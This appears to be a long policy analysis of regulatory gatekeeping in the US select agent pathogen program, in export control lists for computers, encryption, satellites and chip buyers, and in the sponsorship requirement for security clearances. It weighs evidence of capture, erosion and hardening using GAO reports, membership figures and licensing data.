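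The apparent fall from over 400 to 291 in three years may be unreliable, because one registration can cover several laboratories and Morse's "facilities" may not be the same unit. The later counts all use the same unit, and they fell 21% in nine years.

Entry and exit rates help explain the fall in membership. Berger and colleagues report 27 withdrawals in 2015, and the program counts 105 from 2015 to 2024, so 78 came after 2015. The program also revoked one registration in 2023, bringing total exits from 2016 to 2024 to 79. Membership fell by only 61, so about 18 laboratories must have joined. The table divides the number of laboratories that joined or left each year by membership at the start of that year. The last row uses average membership, and the number joining in 2016 is inferred from the other figures.

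| Period | Members | Joined | Left | Entry rate | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 291 | 1 | 16 | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 2023 | 234 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 226 | 7 | 3 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Yearly average, 2016–2024 | about 260 | 2 | 9 | 0.8% | 3.4% |

Each year the list lost nine laboratories, a low exit rate of 3.4%, and gained only two. The shortage of new laboratories therefore deserves at least as much attention as the departures, which people usually emphasize when describing the decline.

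The recovery in 2024 is weaker evidence of renewed interest than it looks, because six of the seven laboratories that joined had applied in earlier years, and new applications fell from six in 2023 to three in 2024. Of the 12 applications that concluded over the two years, seven were approved, five were withdrawn and none were refused. The approval rate is 100% if withdrawals are excluded and 58% if they are counted.

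One of the seven had been waiting since 2019. Slow inspection reports are unlikely to explain that wait, since inspectors' final reports met a target of 30 business days in 88% of cases in 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). A laboratory might apply long before its building is ready, or take years to fix what inspectors found. The published figures don't separate delays caused by the applicant from those caused by the program.

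The rates also don't show whether research stopped when a laboratory left. Some laboratories that withdrew in 2015 and 2016 had moved their work to another institution, some had changed focus, and some wanted less administration. Merging two registrations would reduce the count without affecting any experiment. Transfers of agents between laboratories are a second, rough measure of activity. The program approved 463 transfers in 2015 and 231 in 2024, a much steeper fall than in membership, though laboratories may have been sharing less rather than doing less research.

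Between 2016 and 2024, the number of laboratories registered for Tier 1 agents fell from 142 to 119, or 16%, while the number of registered laboratories without them fell from 134 to 111, or 17%. If the burden of Tier 1 were still driving laboratories out, the first group should have shrunk faster. The comparison starts four years after the rules changed, so it misses laboratories that left immediately. It also counts a laboratory that gave up its Tier 1 agents but stayed registered as a loss for the first group and a gain for the second.

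### A gatekeeper that shares a roof with some members

One possible explanation for the small number of newcomers is that incumbents are keeping others out. Some incumbents are closely tied to the program, which is part of both the CDC and the Department of Agriculture. Both agencies own laboratories that need registration.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that the program was not structurally independent of some of the laboratories it oversaw and had never formally assessed the risks this posed. As a precaution, the CDC had moved its half of the program into an office without registered laboratories in 2003. The agencies later agreed that Agriculture's inspectors would lead inspections of CDC laboratories and that, from March 2015, the CDC's inspectors would lead inspections of Agriculture's. Agriculture's inspectors still led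 at least three inspections of their own department's laboratories after that date, and officials told the auditors that they had overlooked the change.

GAO made 11 recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented. In December 2017 the program adopted a joint procedure for deciding who leads each inspection, and staff now check it before and after every visit. The Department of Agriculture put in writing a direct reporting line from its half of the program to the head of the agency. An outside review finished in March 2019 made eight more recommendations, and a senior official said an independent board would keep assessing the risks.

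Part of this fix was to narrow the commitment. The 2015 agreement covered every laboratory the Department of Agriculture owned, while the 2017 procedure covers only those owned by the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, the agency within the department that helps run the program. One of the three inspections that violated the old agreement was at a laboratory owned by another of the department's agencies, so it would be allowed today. Britain went further and put its oversight of pathogen laboratories under an independent safety agency.

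This is weak evidence of capture. An inspector who goes easy on colleagues raises a safety concern but doesn't keep anyone else out. GAO did not report that federal laboratories had lobbied against newcomers or that the program had refused any on their behalf. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the conflict of interest provides an opportunity for capture, but evidence of a policy shift and of the pressure behind it is still missing. Federal bodies also make up only 13% of members.

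GAO's experts made a complaint more relevant to ossification, that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials even though a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Inspectors also checked that a "Rob" in the records matched a registered "Robert". These controls are meant to prevent theft, but laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and the serious incidents of 2014 and 2015 were accidents. Agriculture officials replied that their mandate was security, and that it is easier to check a lock than to check whether someone works safely. By 2020 the program was using risk scores to schedule inspections, but it based them on a laboratory's size, agents and past violations rather than on which activities cause accidents.

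### Research grew, but each paper cost more

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for the laws' effects in published research. It counted the authors and institutions on papers about the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after 2002, and measured the number of papers against federal research funding. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover, as a control.

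The numbers of papers and new authors both increased after the laws took effect, which is evidence that the laws did not crush the field. Even after adjustment for funding, new scientists were entering work on live anthrax and Ebola, and there was no similar trend for *Klebsiella*. Many of the newcomers didn't stay, though some may have been students who finished their degrees. More institutions took part, and collaboration did not become concentrated around a few gatekeepers. Overall, these findings count against the hardening account, at least for the first few years.

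However, the cost per paper rose. The table gives Morse's average number of papers per million dollars of funding and adds the ratio between the two periods.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on listed agents had become two to five times as expensive, and The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* led with the anthrax figure. But *Klebsiella* papers also became 1.5 times as expensive, although no new rules applied to that research. Dividing by 1.5 to adjust for this leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

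Extra funding may explain much of even this smaller increase. The anthrax letters led to the laws and a large increase in biodefence funding at almost the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects. Suppose a field received 10 million dollars and produced 170 papers, then received 80 million and produced 240. Its output would have grown by 41%, while papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3. That fall could happen without any regulation if the extra money went on buildings, equipment and long vaccine projects, or if there weren't enough trained people to spend it well.

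Morse adds other explanations, including costlier laboratory animals, more animal studies in high-containment laboratories, and universities requiring scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. He worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework, so he had some stake in the answer, but his objections are sound. The researchers also acknowledged that their data were soft.

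The growth in papers also doesn't show that the rules left research unharmed. Anthrax and Ebola were about as well placed as any listed agents to attract funding after 2001, and that funding could hide a heavy regulatory burden, whereas research on a little-known livestock disease had no such funding to offset it. The study came out before Tier 1 existed, so it can't explain the decline in registered laboratories after 2015.

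### Who gave up

Berger and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety staff, companies, and public health and veterinary laboratories about the 2012 and 2017 changes, and many of the answers also concerned the 2005 rules. The interviews were few and were meant to find costs, so they can't show how common any problem was. But they do show how laboratories came to leave the program, which its figures omit.

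Maintaining security equipment cost about as much as buying it. Assessing one person for Tier 1 work could cost over $2,000, and proving that a laboratory's methods killed its pathogens cost from about $100,000 to several million dollars. One researcher estimated that he spent 20 to 25% of his working time on administration. Several veterinary laboratories left the program partly because they feared penalties for paperwork mistakes. Others that had never registered stopped testing for listed diseases to avoid having to report them.

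Whether a laboratory could bear these costs depended on its funding. Laboratories with military funding already met similar standards before 2012. Contract research organisations, which run experiments for other companies, added the cost to their fees, and government agencies that fund vaccine development ended up paying much of it. State public health laboratories and veterinary laboratories had little outside money, and the average veterinary laboratory was about 40 years old and expensive to refit. Many of these laboratories also test for dozens of diseases in one shared space, so nearly all staff would have needed vetting.

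This is the fixed-cost version of the hardening account, and one fact seems to count against it. The program reports that universities, companies and government laboratories have each made up about the same share of its members since 2015. If the rules were still driving out state laboratories in particular, their share should have fallen. Perhaps the most vulnerable had already left by then, since Berger and colleagues describe many departures after the 2005 and 2012 rules. Companies accounted for six of the ten withdrawals in 2023 and 2024, although they make up only about a sixth of members. That would fit a shift to contract laboratories, but ten withdrawals is a small sample.

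A company that leaves the list, then, can still pay a contract laboratory to test its vaccine. A university loses more, because its students trained by doing the work. Several institutions had cut back on visiting scientists, and those that had closed their programs told interviewers they were unlikely to reopen them, even for a new recruit who wanted to work on a listed agent. A rule that drives such a laboratory out can therefore keep reducing research after the original cost has gone.

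Loss of interest is the hardest explanation to rule out, but a comparison in the interviews helps. Universities that had recently hired few or no researchers for listed agents were still hiring people to study tuberculosis and other organisms that need similar containment but no registration. Interest in dangerous microbes in general had evidently not disappeared. However, the interviews can't exclude the possibility that biodefence funding shrank while tuberculosis funding did not.

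SARS offers stronger evidence that registration shrank legitimate research. Scientists studied the virus freely until 2012, when officials added it to the item list. Many then closed their SARS programs and moved to unlisted viruses. One knew the paperwork from earlier work with a listed agent and left mainly to avoid it. Some would have moved on anyway, since the SARS epidemic had ended years earlier, but fading interest normally shrinks a field gradually, and these researchers stopped when officials listed the virus.

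Vetting probably reduced legitimate use by making it slow and expensive rather than by refusing people. The effect was clearest in diagnostic laboratories and in fields without a surge of funding. In anthrax and Ebola research, funding more than offset the effect during the 2000s. It is unclear how much of the decline since 2015 is due to the rules, and a fair share could be ordinary loss of interest.

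The evidence is mixed on whether the loss was worth it. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said these agents should be regulated, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the regulations. Having fewer laboratories also leaves fewer places where something can go wrong. But of the 273 accidental releases reported in 2024, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, typically ones that test samples and find a listed agent unexpectedly. None of the releases made anyone ill. Driving veterinary laboratories away from testing doesn't stop infected samples from reaching them, and it could delay the discovery of an outbreak.

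Researchers could better estimate the rules' effect by studying the reverse of the SARS case, when officials take an organism off the item list. They could count the laboratories that had never registered but start publishing on the organism within a few years, and compare them with laboratories studying similar organisms that stayed on the list.

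## Export lists: do controls follow the technology, and who gets them changed?

American export controls have changed constantly, while the pathogen item list barely changed for a decade, so export controls are better evidence of what makes a gatekeeper change its rules. Controls on computers and encryption loosened as the technology spread. Much of the pressure to loosen them, and some of the evidence for doing so, came from the firms that sold the technology. The rules for the lists of foreign buyers, by contrast, make it easier to exclude a buyer than to admit one, and since 2025 Washington has also used these lists in negotiations.

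### Who can change each list

An American exporter of dual-use goods has to check three lists. The Commerce Control List described about 2,400 items in 2008, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008). (The State Department runs a separate, stricter Munitions List for weapons.) The Entity List names blocked foreign buyers. The Validated End-User program names foreign buyers vetted in advance, so that their suppliers can ship them approved items without a licence.

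| List | What a new entry does | Who decides | Industry's formal voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Control List | Puts a good under control | BIS, with the Defense, State and Energy departments, often after agreement with allies | Advisory committees, public comments when BIS invites them, requests for a study of foreign supply |
| Entity List | Blocks a buyer | A committee of the same departments, by majority; removal takes a unanimous vote | The listed party can ask for removal |
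| Validated End-User list | Frees a buyer's suppliers from needing licences | The same committee, unanimously; removal takes a majority | The buyer, or someone acting for it, can apply |

On both lists of buyers, a majority of the committee can restrict access, but widening it requires a unanimous vote. Suppose each of four departments independently has an 80% chance of favouring a particular buyer. The chance that all four agree to admit it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the buyer is already a validated end-user, the chance that at least three of the four vote to remove it is only about 3%. Real departments influence one another and can appeal when they disagree, but the rule still makes an incumbent much more likely to keep its place than an equally good newcomer is to gain one.

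Industry's most regular access is through technical advisory committees. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes them as panels of government and industry representatives that advise the Commerce Department on technical limits and on how it runs the controls. The industry members come from firms whose products are or might be controlled, with some balance between large and small firms. Since these firms sell the controlled goods, any bias in their advice probably favours loosening the controls.

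Their influence has limits. SEMI, the trade association for makers of chipmaking equipment, told GAO it had submitted several proposals to free equipment from control, for American officials to raise at the Wassenaar Arrangement, where about 40 countries coordinate controls on dual-use goods. None succeeded. Manufacturers had also stopped asking for foreign availability assessments, official studies of whether buyers can get enough comparable goods elsewhere to make an American control pointless. The studies took a lot of work and had never freed any of their equipment. According to USINFO (2002), the Commerce Department had not done one on semiconductors since 1987.

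Informal routes worked better. When the Commerce Department planned new controls on goods for China's military, it asked the public which ones were available from other countries, and cut the list from 47 items to 31. It also dropped a planned study of the chip equipment industry's competitiveness after industry representatives agreed it was unnecessary. Neither decision is good evidence of regulatory capture, since controlling goods that China can buy elsewhere achieves little and the study wasn't about security. But both relied on information from firms with money at stake, and the department rarely commissioned its own research.

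### Computer limits rose nearly a thousandfold

People use fast computers to forecast the weather, but also to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s, American officials controlled their export by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter needed a licence to send a computer above the limit to a sensitive country such as China, India or Russia. The table shows the main changes. Its first two rows give the official definition of a supercomputer, and the later rows give the limit for sensitive countries.

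| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users | 4.7-fold (civilian) |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian users | 1.8-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | 2.3-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

The figures for 1999 and 2001 come from the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called (*Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*, 1999; Bureau of Export Administration, 2001). Presidents raised the limit seven times in eight years, counting another rise in February 2000.

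Between January 1996 and January 2002, the civilian limit doubled about every 15 months, roughly as fast as computers were improving. But from August 2000 it doubled every six months, much faster than any chip improved. The limit for military users rose even more, from 2,000 to 28,000 in under five years, because officials decided that it no longer made sense to treat military and civilian users separately. According to the Federal Register notice (2000), buyers anywhere could now get the parts to upgrade a smaller machine.

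*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 limit had still applied, many exporters would have needed a licence to send an ordinary office computer to a customer in India.

Industry lobbied for increases from the start. Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* reproduces a news story about the first increase, which President Clinton announced in 1993. An alliance of 13 large computer companies had spent six weeks bringing chief executives to Washington to convey a sense of crisis. The chairman of Silicon Graphics, a computer manufacturer, raised the matter with Clinton over lunch, and Clinton then sent aides a note telling them to be bolder.

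The 1996 increase had better support. GAO (1998) describes a study led by the computer scientist Seymour Goodman, which concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and steadily less effective. Officials set the civilian limit at that level. But foreign competition was weaker than the industry suggested. In another 1998 report, GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies, which also had to obey American controls, dominated the overseas market. Two of the three Japanese firms that competed worldwide said they had sold nothing to the countries in question.

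### The best-documented increase

The January 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS is unusually well documented because Congress had required the President to justify each change and its own auditors to check the justification. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the process began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. They also said that China was the key long-term market and that foreign firms would capture it if the limit stayed the same.

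The President's report to Congress named ten companies as makers of these servers, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Dan Hoydysh had testified to the Senate as both a director at Unisys and co-chair of the coalition (Hoydysh, 2000, *Statement of Dan Hoydysh*). Unisys was well placed to benefit, though this doesn't show that it wrote the letter. Commerce officials had not commissioned a foreign availability assessment because, they said, the industry had already made its case informally.

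Foreign competitors were very unlikely to have been capturing the market, since Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India in 2001. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000, so the American increase let American firms sell machines without a licence when their rivals needed one.

The law also required the President's report to cover every significant military use of the newly freed computers and the effect on national security, but the report covered neither properly. A 2001 study by the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would help China's weapons designers fill gaps in their program. Defence officials told GAO that the government had based the new limit on the market and on what it thought it could control. The limit was keeping up with the technology but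 no longer reflected the danger.

This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in the pathogen program. The law set a standard for the public interest, officials changed the policy without meeting that standard, and the change began with an industry letter. It is much less clear that the public lost anything substantial. In 2001, exporters filed only 16 applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000, and the Commerce Department approved 15 of them. Licensing let officials set conditions on a computer's location and use, but China controlled the inspection schedule, and more than 700 checks were overdue.

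The State Department defended the change by arguing that the control no longer worked, because a country could link many ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO had itself made this argument in 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS and clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000. But a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine, and that without a manufacturer's software its operators had to do a lot by hand. So the old limit would probably have inconvenienced a weapons program without stopping it.

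Other governments soon accepted the new limit. BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the Wassenaar members' revisions of December 2002 led to a general limit of 190,000. These governments had their own computer makers to please, but their agreement suggests that the American decision was early rather than reckless.

On GAO's advice, the Commerce Department convened an expert panel, which replaced MTOPS with a more accurate measure in 2006. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials still couldn't document how they had chosen the new limit. Of the 29 computers they had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, exporters could now sell all but one to countries such as China without a licence or conditions.

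Congress resisted more than presidents did, and computer firms evidently could get the limit raised but not get rid of the system that set it. CCIA's *Don't Turn Back the Clock on Computer Exports* (1997), a statement from another computer trade association, called a proposal to restore some controls futile. Congress nonetheless passed a law requiring exporters to give notice of certain sales. If any one of the Defense, Energy or State departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing these requirements.

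### Encryption and satellites

Controls on encryption loosened too, although computer firms had more help. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list in 1996. This had limited effect at first, because the government still tied exports of stronger products to plans to let it recover the keys. In January 2000, new rules let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

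Nearly every possible pressure favoured looser encryption controls. Foreign firms sold strong encryption, and anyone could copy the code over the internet. American software companies lobbied hard, and more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. In May 1999, an appeals court panel ruled two to one that requiring the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code violated his freedom of speech. The government announced its new policy four months later. But the court was about to rehear the case, and the House bill was still pending, so the timing can't show which pressure mattered most. The courts also had grounds to intervene that they lacked with most goods, because people can publish computer code, and requiring a licence to publish looks like censorship.

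Commercial satellites went the other way. Clinton had moved the last of them to the Commerce list in 1996, the same year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed shortly after launch. American companies helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress concluded that the companies' advice could improve China's missiles. Congress put satellites back on the Munitions List from March 1999 and took away the President's power to remove them. Congress returned that power in a law signed in January 2013, after the Defense and State departments reported that most communications satellites could safely come off the list. Many satellites and parts went back to the Commerce list in 2014, though a ban on sending them to China remained.

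American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell after 1999, and they blamed the stricter list. The list gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid American parts, because a single one could bring a whole satellite under American control. A European manufacturer advertised satellites with no American parts. But the end of the telecommunications boom also cut orders, and European firms were already becoming stronger competitors. Market share is also a poor measure in such a small market. If the world orders 20 large satellites in a year, losing four contracts for any reason lowers a country's share by 20 percentage points.

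Satellite controls differed from computer controls mostly in who could change the list. A president could raise the computer limit by sending Congress a report, and did so whenever the industry made a good enough case. Moving satellites to another list required a new law, which took 14 years. Congress had tightened the satellite rules after a visible incident, as the erosion account predicts, but had not provided a way to loosen them when the technology spread.

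### Pre-approval helped a few established buyers

The Commerce Department created the Validated End-User program in June 2007 to reward companies in China that had long licensing histories and a record of using American goods for civilian purposes. The department checked each applicant's compliance record, ownership and intended purchases, and asked the intelligence agencies about the applicant. A committee then voted on the application.

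Five companies qualified that October. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson, they had imported about $54.3 million worth of American goods under licence in 2006, or 18% of all licensed exports to China. The government hoped that five more would bring the share to 40%. GAO reported that officials made no visits before approving the first five, because they already knew the companies from past applications. Carpenter's model explains this advantage by familiarity, without lobbying. Relying on past applications also meant that the program could do little for a company that had no record of them.

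Few suppliers used the program. By June 2008, it had carried about 6% of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and only one of the three companies approved to receive chipmaking equipment or materials through it had received any. One company was still upgrading its systems, and another blamed a slump in the industry.

China's government also barred companies from hosting foreign inspectors without its permission, and asked Washington to approve no more buyers until the two governments had agreed on inspections. The Commerce Department therefore asked the approved companies to get a Chinese government statement for their shipments. Some suppliers found this requirement more trouble than an ordinary licence. GAO recommended suspending the program until the inspection problem was solved, but the department disagreed and kept it going.

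The program became much more valuable after Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. In 2023 the Biden administration expanded it to let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American equipment into their Chinese plants without licences. In August 2025, BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of this arrangement. BIS called the program a Biden-era loophole, although the Bush administration had created it, and objected that no American-owned plant had the same privilege. The decision was therefore openly meant to help domestic competitors, but that isn't evidence that they asked for it.

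BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three companies from the list at the end of that year: the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its Nanjing plant, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. Incumbents were secure under the voting rule only until the administration wanted them removed.

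BIS expected the change to generate 1,000 more licence applications a year, but the outcome was less disruptive. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that the two Korean companies had received approval for a year. Cao (2025), in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*, reported TSMC's statement that its annual licence spared its suppliers from applying one by one. These annual approvals work much like the old status, except that they expire every December and BIS has said it won't license equipment to expand or upgrade the plants.

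The yearly deadline gives the government leverage. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that SK Hynix was negotiating its 2027 licence for maintaining the Dalian plant, along with permission to put equipment into an empty room it had built there in 2023. The company argued that filling the room was not expansion. It also told officials that it needed the extra income from Dalian to help pay for two memory chip plants in New York, which would cost about $45 billion. Executives at its American subsidiary had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August and had revised their applications with the department. By early November, BIS had neither granted nor refused permission to fill the room.

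A licence that must be renewed every year forces the gatekeeper to look at each case again, but it also makes the buyer justify keeping its access. A company that can offer a New York factory can do that better than a small one that has only a clean record. A sunset rule on the restriction itself would instead make officials justify keeping buyers out.

### Blocked buyers became part of trade talks

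The Entity List has grown longer, and its purpose has broadened. In 2000, GAO described it as a list of foreign buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The law now allows BIS to list anyone it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. BIS's additions in 2025 suggest that access was still narrowing, but the names on the list are an unreliable measure of access, because a blocked company can buy through a subsidiary that isn't listed.

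BIS tried to close that gap in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The rule would have blocked many more buyers without BIS having to find and name each one. If a listed firm owned 60% of each of ten subsidiaries, for example, all ten would have been covered automatically.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, after trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 and put off considering public comments until a later rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that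 Beijing was likewise suspending its own ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities for another two months, in line with the agreement reached at the two countries' latest trade talks. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is still suspended.

Diplomacy has probably delayed new listings too. *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma* (Li, 2026) reported in June that Washington had delayed listing more than 100 entities, including the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, and linked the delay to efforts to contain tensions with Beijing. If the government thought these companies were dangerous enough to list, the delay is a kind of erosion of the controls. But American sellers may not have caused it, and a government may reasonably give up some security for something it values more. Outsiders can't judge the exchange without knowing what Washington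 received.

Chip controls were tightening at the same time. Days after the government extended the suspension, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences to export these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because someone there might pass them on. In June, a directive on Anthropic's models had extended export controls to AI models themselves.

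Two parts of the November rule favour established firms. Companies with American headquarters don't need the new licence in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. And a chip factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless it can show otherwise. It has fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS confines this change to designers in countries that need a licence for such chips. Both provisions may have good security reasons, since officials can more easily hold a known company to account, but a new foreign chip designer now faces more obstacles than an approved one.

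The rule also makes it less clear who the gatekeeper is. It bears BIS's name, but BIS (2026) described it in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Advisory committees and comment periods let industry present its views to BIS, but they matter less when another part of government makes the decision.

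### Why goods and buyers moved differently

The erosion account explains the computer limits fairly well, since the sellers were organised and the harm was hard to trace. It works less well for encryption, because courts and legislators were also pushing for change, and it fails for satellites, whose makers wanted looser rules for 14 years and didn't get them. It also overstates the sellers' influence. Ordinary computers would have exceeded the 1996 limit even without lobbying, and a control that covered them would have hindered exporters more than it protected anyone.

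A decision about a named buyer is easier to trace to the officials who made it. An official who approves a company that later supplies China's army can expect criticism, so every department has a reason to use its veto. The excluded company is foreign and has no vote in US elections, and its American suppliers may not think one customer is worth challenging the decision for. These conditions favor hardening, as do the voting rules.

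Bargaining has recently overridden both tendencies. In November 2026, within about ten days, the government suspended a restriction on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries and tightened another, on advanced chips. This is hard to explain as a steady drift in either direction. Officials may have thought that the chips were more dangerous, but that would not easily explain why the suspension ran for the same two months as China's, when the risk from the subsidiaries hadn't changed.

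## Security clearances: does needing a sponsor keep newcomers out?

Foreign buyers can ask on their own to join or leave the American export lists, but an American needs a sponsor before applying for a security clearance. This requirement keeps out new companies much more than new people. Employers routinely sponsor the individuals they hire, but a company usually needs classified work before anyone will sponsor it, and the firms best placed to offer that work may be its competitors. Agencies that don't compete with newcomers have recently started sponsoring them, though only a few so far.

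### How a person gets cleared

The process starts when a sponsor has a job that requires access to secrets. The applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the results under 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and money problems. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, makes 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

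Vetting continues after approval. Until the early 2020s, investigators re-examined people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. Automated systems now check records continuously and alert officials to problems such as an arrest.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported these average waits for contractors' employees in mid-2026:

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
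|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The wait gives employers a reason to prefer people who are already cleared. A contractor that hired an uncleared engineer at $150,000 a year, and had no unclassified work to offer, would pay about $100,000 in salary during a 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance. An engineer with a current clearance could start almost at once.

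Interim approvals shorten the wait to start work. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80% of people going through vetting can start before the final decision. But that figure includes many government jobs that involve no secrets, and only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

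### The circle a new company faces

A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its staff can work on classified contracts. Despite the name, the clearance applies to the business rather than its building. *BRIDGES*, a guide from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lists the main requirements. The company must be American, have a record of honest dealing, be free of serious foreign control, and need classified information for a legitimate government purchase.

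The last requirement is the obstacle, because a company "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination" under the federal rule that Jones quotes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*. A government agency or a cleared contractor must send DCSA a request explaining why the company needs access. If DCSA agrees, the company submits its ownership and business records and names its key managers, who need personal clearances. DARPA estimated that a Secret facility clearance would take four to six months and that higher levels would take longer. The government charges nothing for the clearance, but it lasts only as long as the company has an active classified contract.

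A new company can therefore need a classified contract to get a clearance and a clearance to win a classified contract. *DARPA’s BRIDGES Program Offers Pathfinder for Acquisition Innovation* (Chang) quotes Tim Lockhart, a DARPA adviser, who called this a long-standing catch-22. A large contractor can sponsor a smaller one as its subcontractor, but the large contractor then decides which newcomers get in, and it has little reason to sponsor a company whose product could replace its own.

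*Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation* (Astafan, Browning and colleagues, 2023) reports that secure premises and equipment cost so much that many small firms work under a large contractor's clearance, in its buildings. They can sell their labour this way, but they have less freedom to develop and offer their own products. The study can't show how common the problem is, because it relied on discussions with officials and a limited set of companies, and its topic sponsor was a Pentagon office that had heard complaints from small firms.

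Other evidence supports its account of the costs. James reports in the military journal *Æther* that a room secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence can cost up to twice as much as the ordinary commercial buildings that the government uses. A start-up may have to pay for such a room before winning its first contract.

Paperwork also seems to be hard for beginners. DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to Jones. *What DCSA Actually Does*, from the same job board, reports that DCSA rejected only 3.4% of packages for individuals' clearances at the start in early 2026. Some of this gap exists because the two processes have different requirements. But experience may matter too, since contractors submit individuals' packages all the time, while a company may go through the facility clearance process only once.

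None of this establishes capture, since large contractors may never have asked for the sponsorship rule, and the rule has a reasonable public purpose. Without it, DCSA would have to vet any company interested in classified work, and it already struggles to supervise those it has approved. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities and about 4,600 security reviews a year. At that rate, a facility would be reviewed every 2.7 years on average, although Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. Reviews in 2025 recorded 815 violations. Officials who feared blame for a leak would have good reason to be wary of admitting thousands of new companies.

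### Agencies as sponsors

DARPA's BRIDGES pilot, which began in March 2023 and ran for 30 months, tested a way for small companies without classified work to be sponsored for a clearance. A company sent in a proposal of about four pages on a topic the government had chosen. If DARPA liked it, the company joined a consortium, and membership counted as the classified work it needed for sponsorship. Members received $50,000 a year, had access to shared secure offices, and met officials every quarter to hear about problems the officials could not discuss in public.

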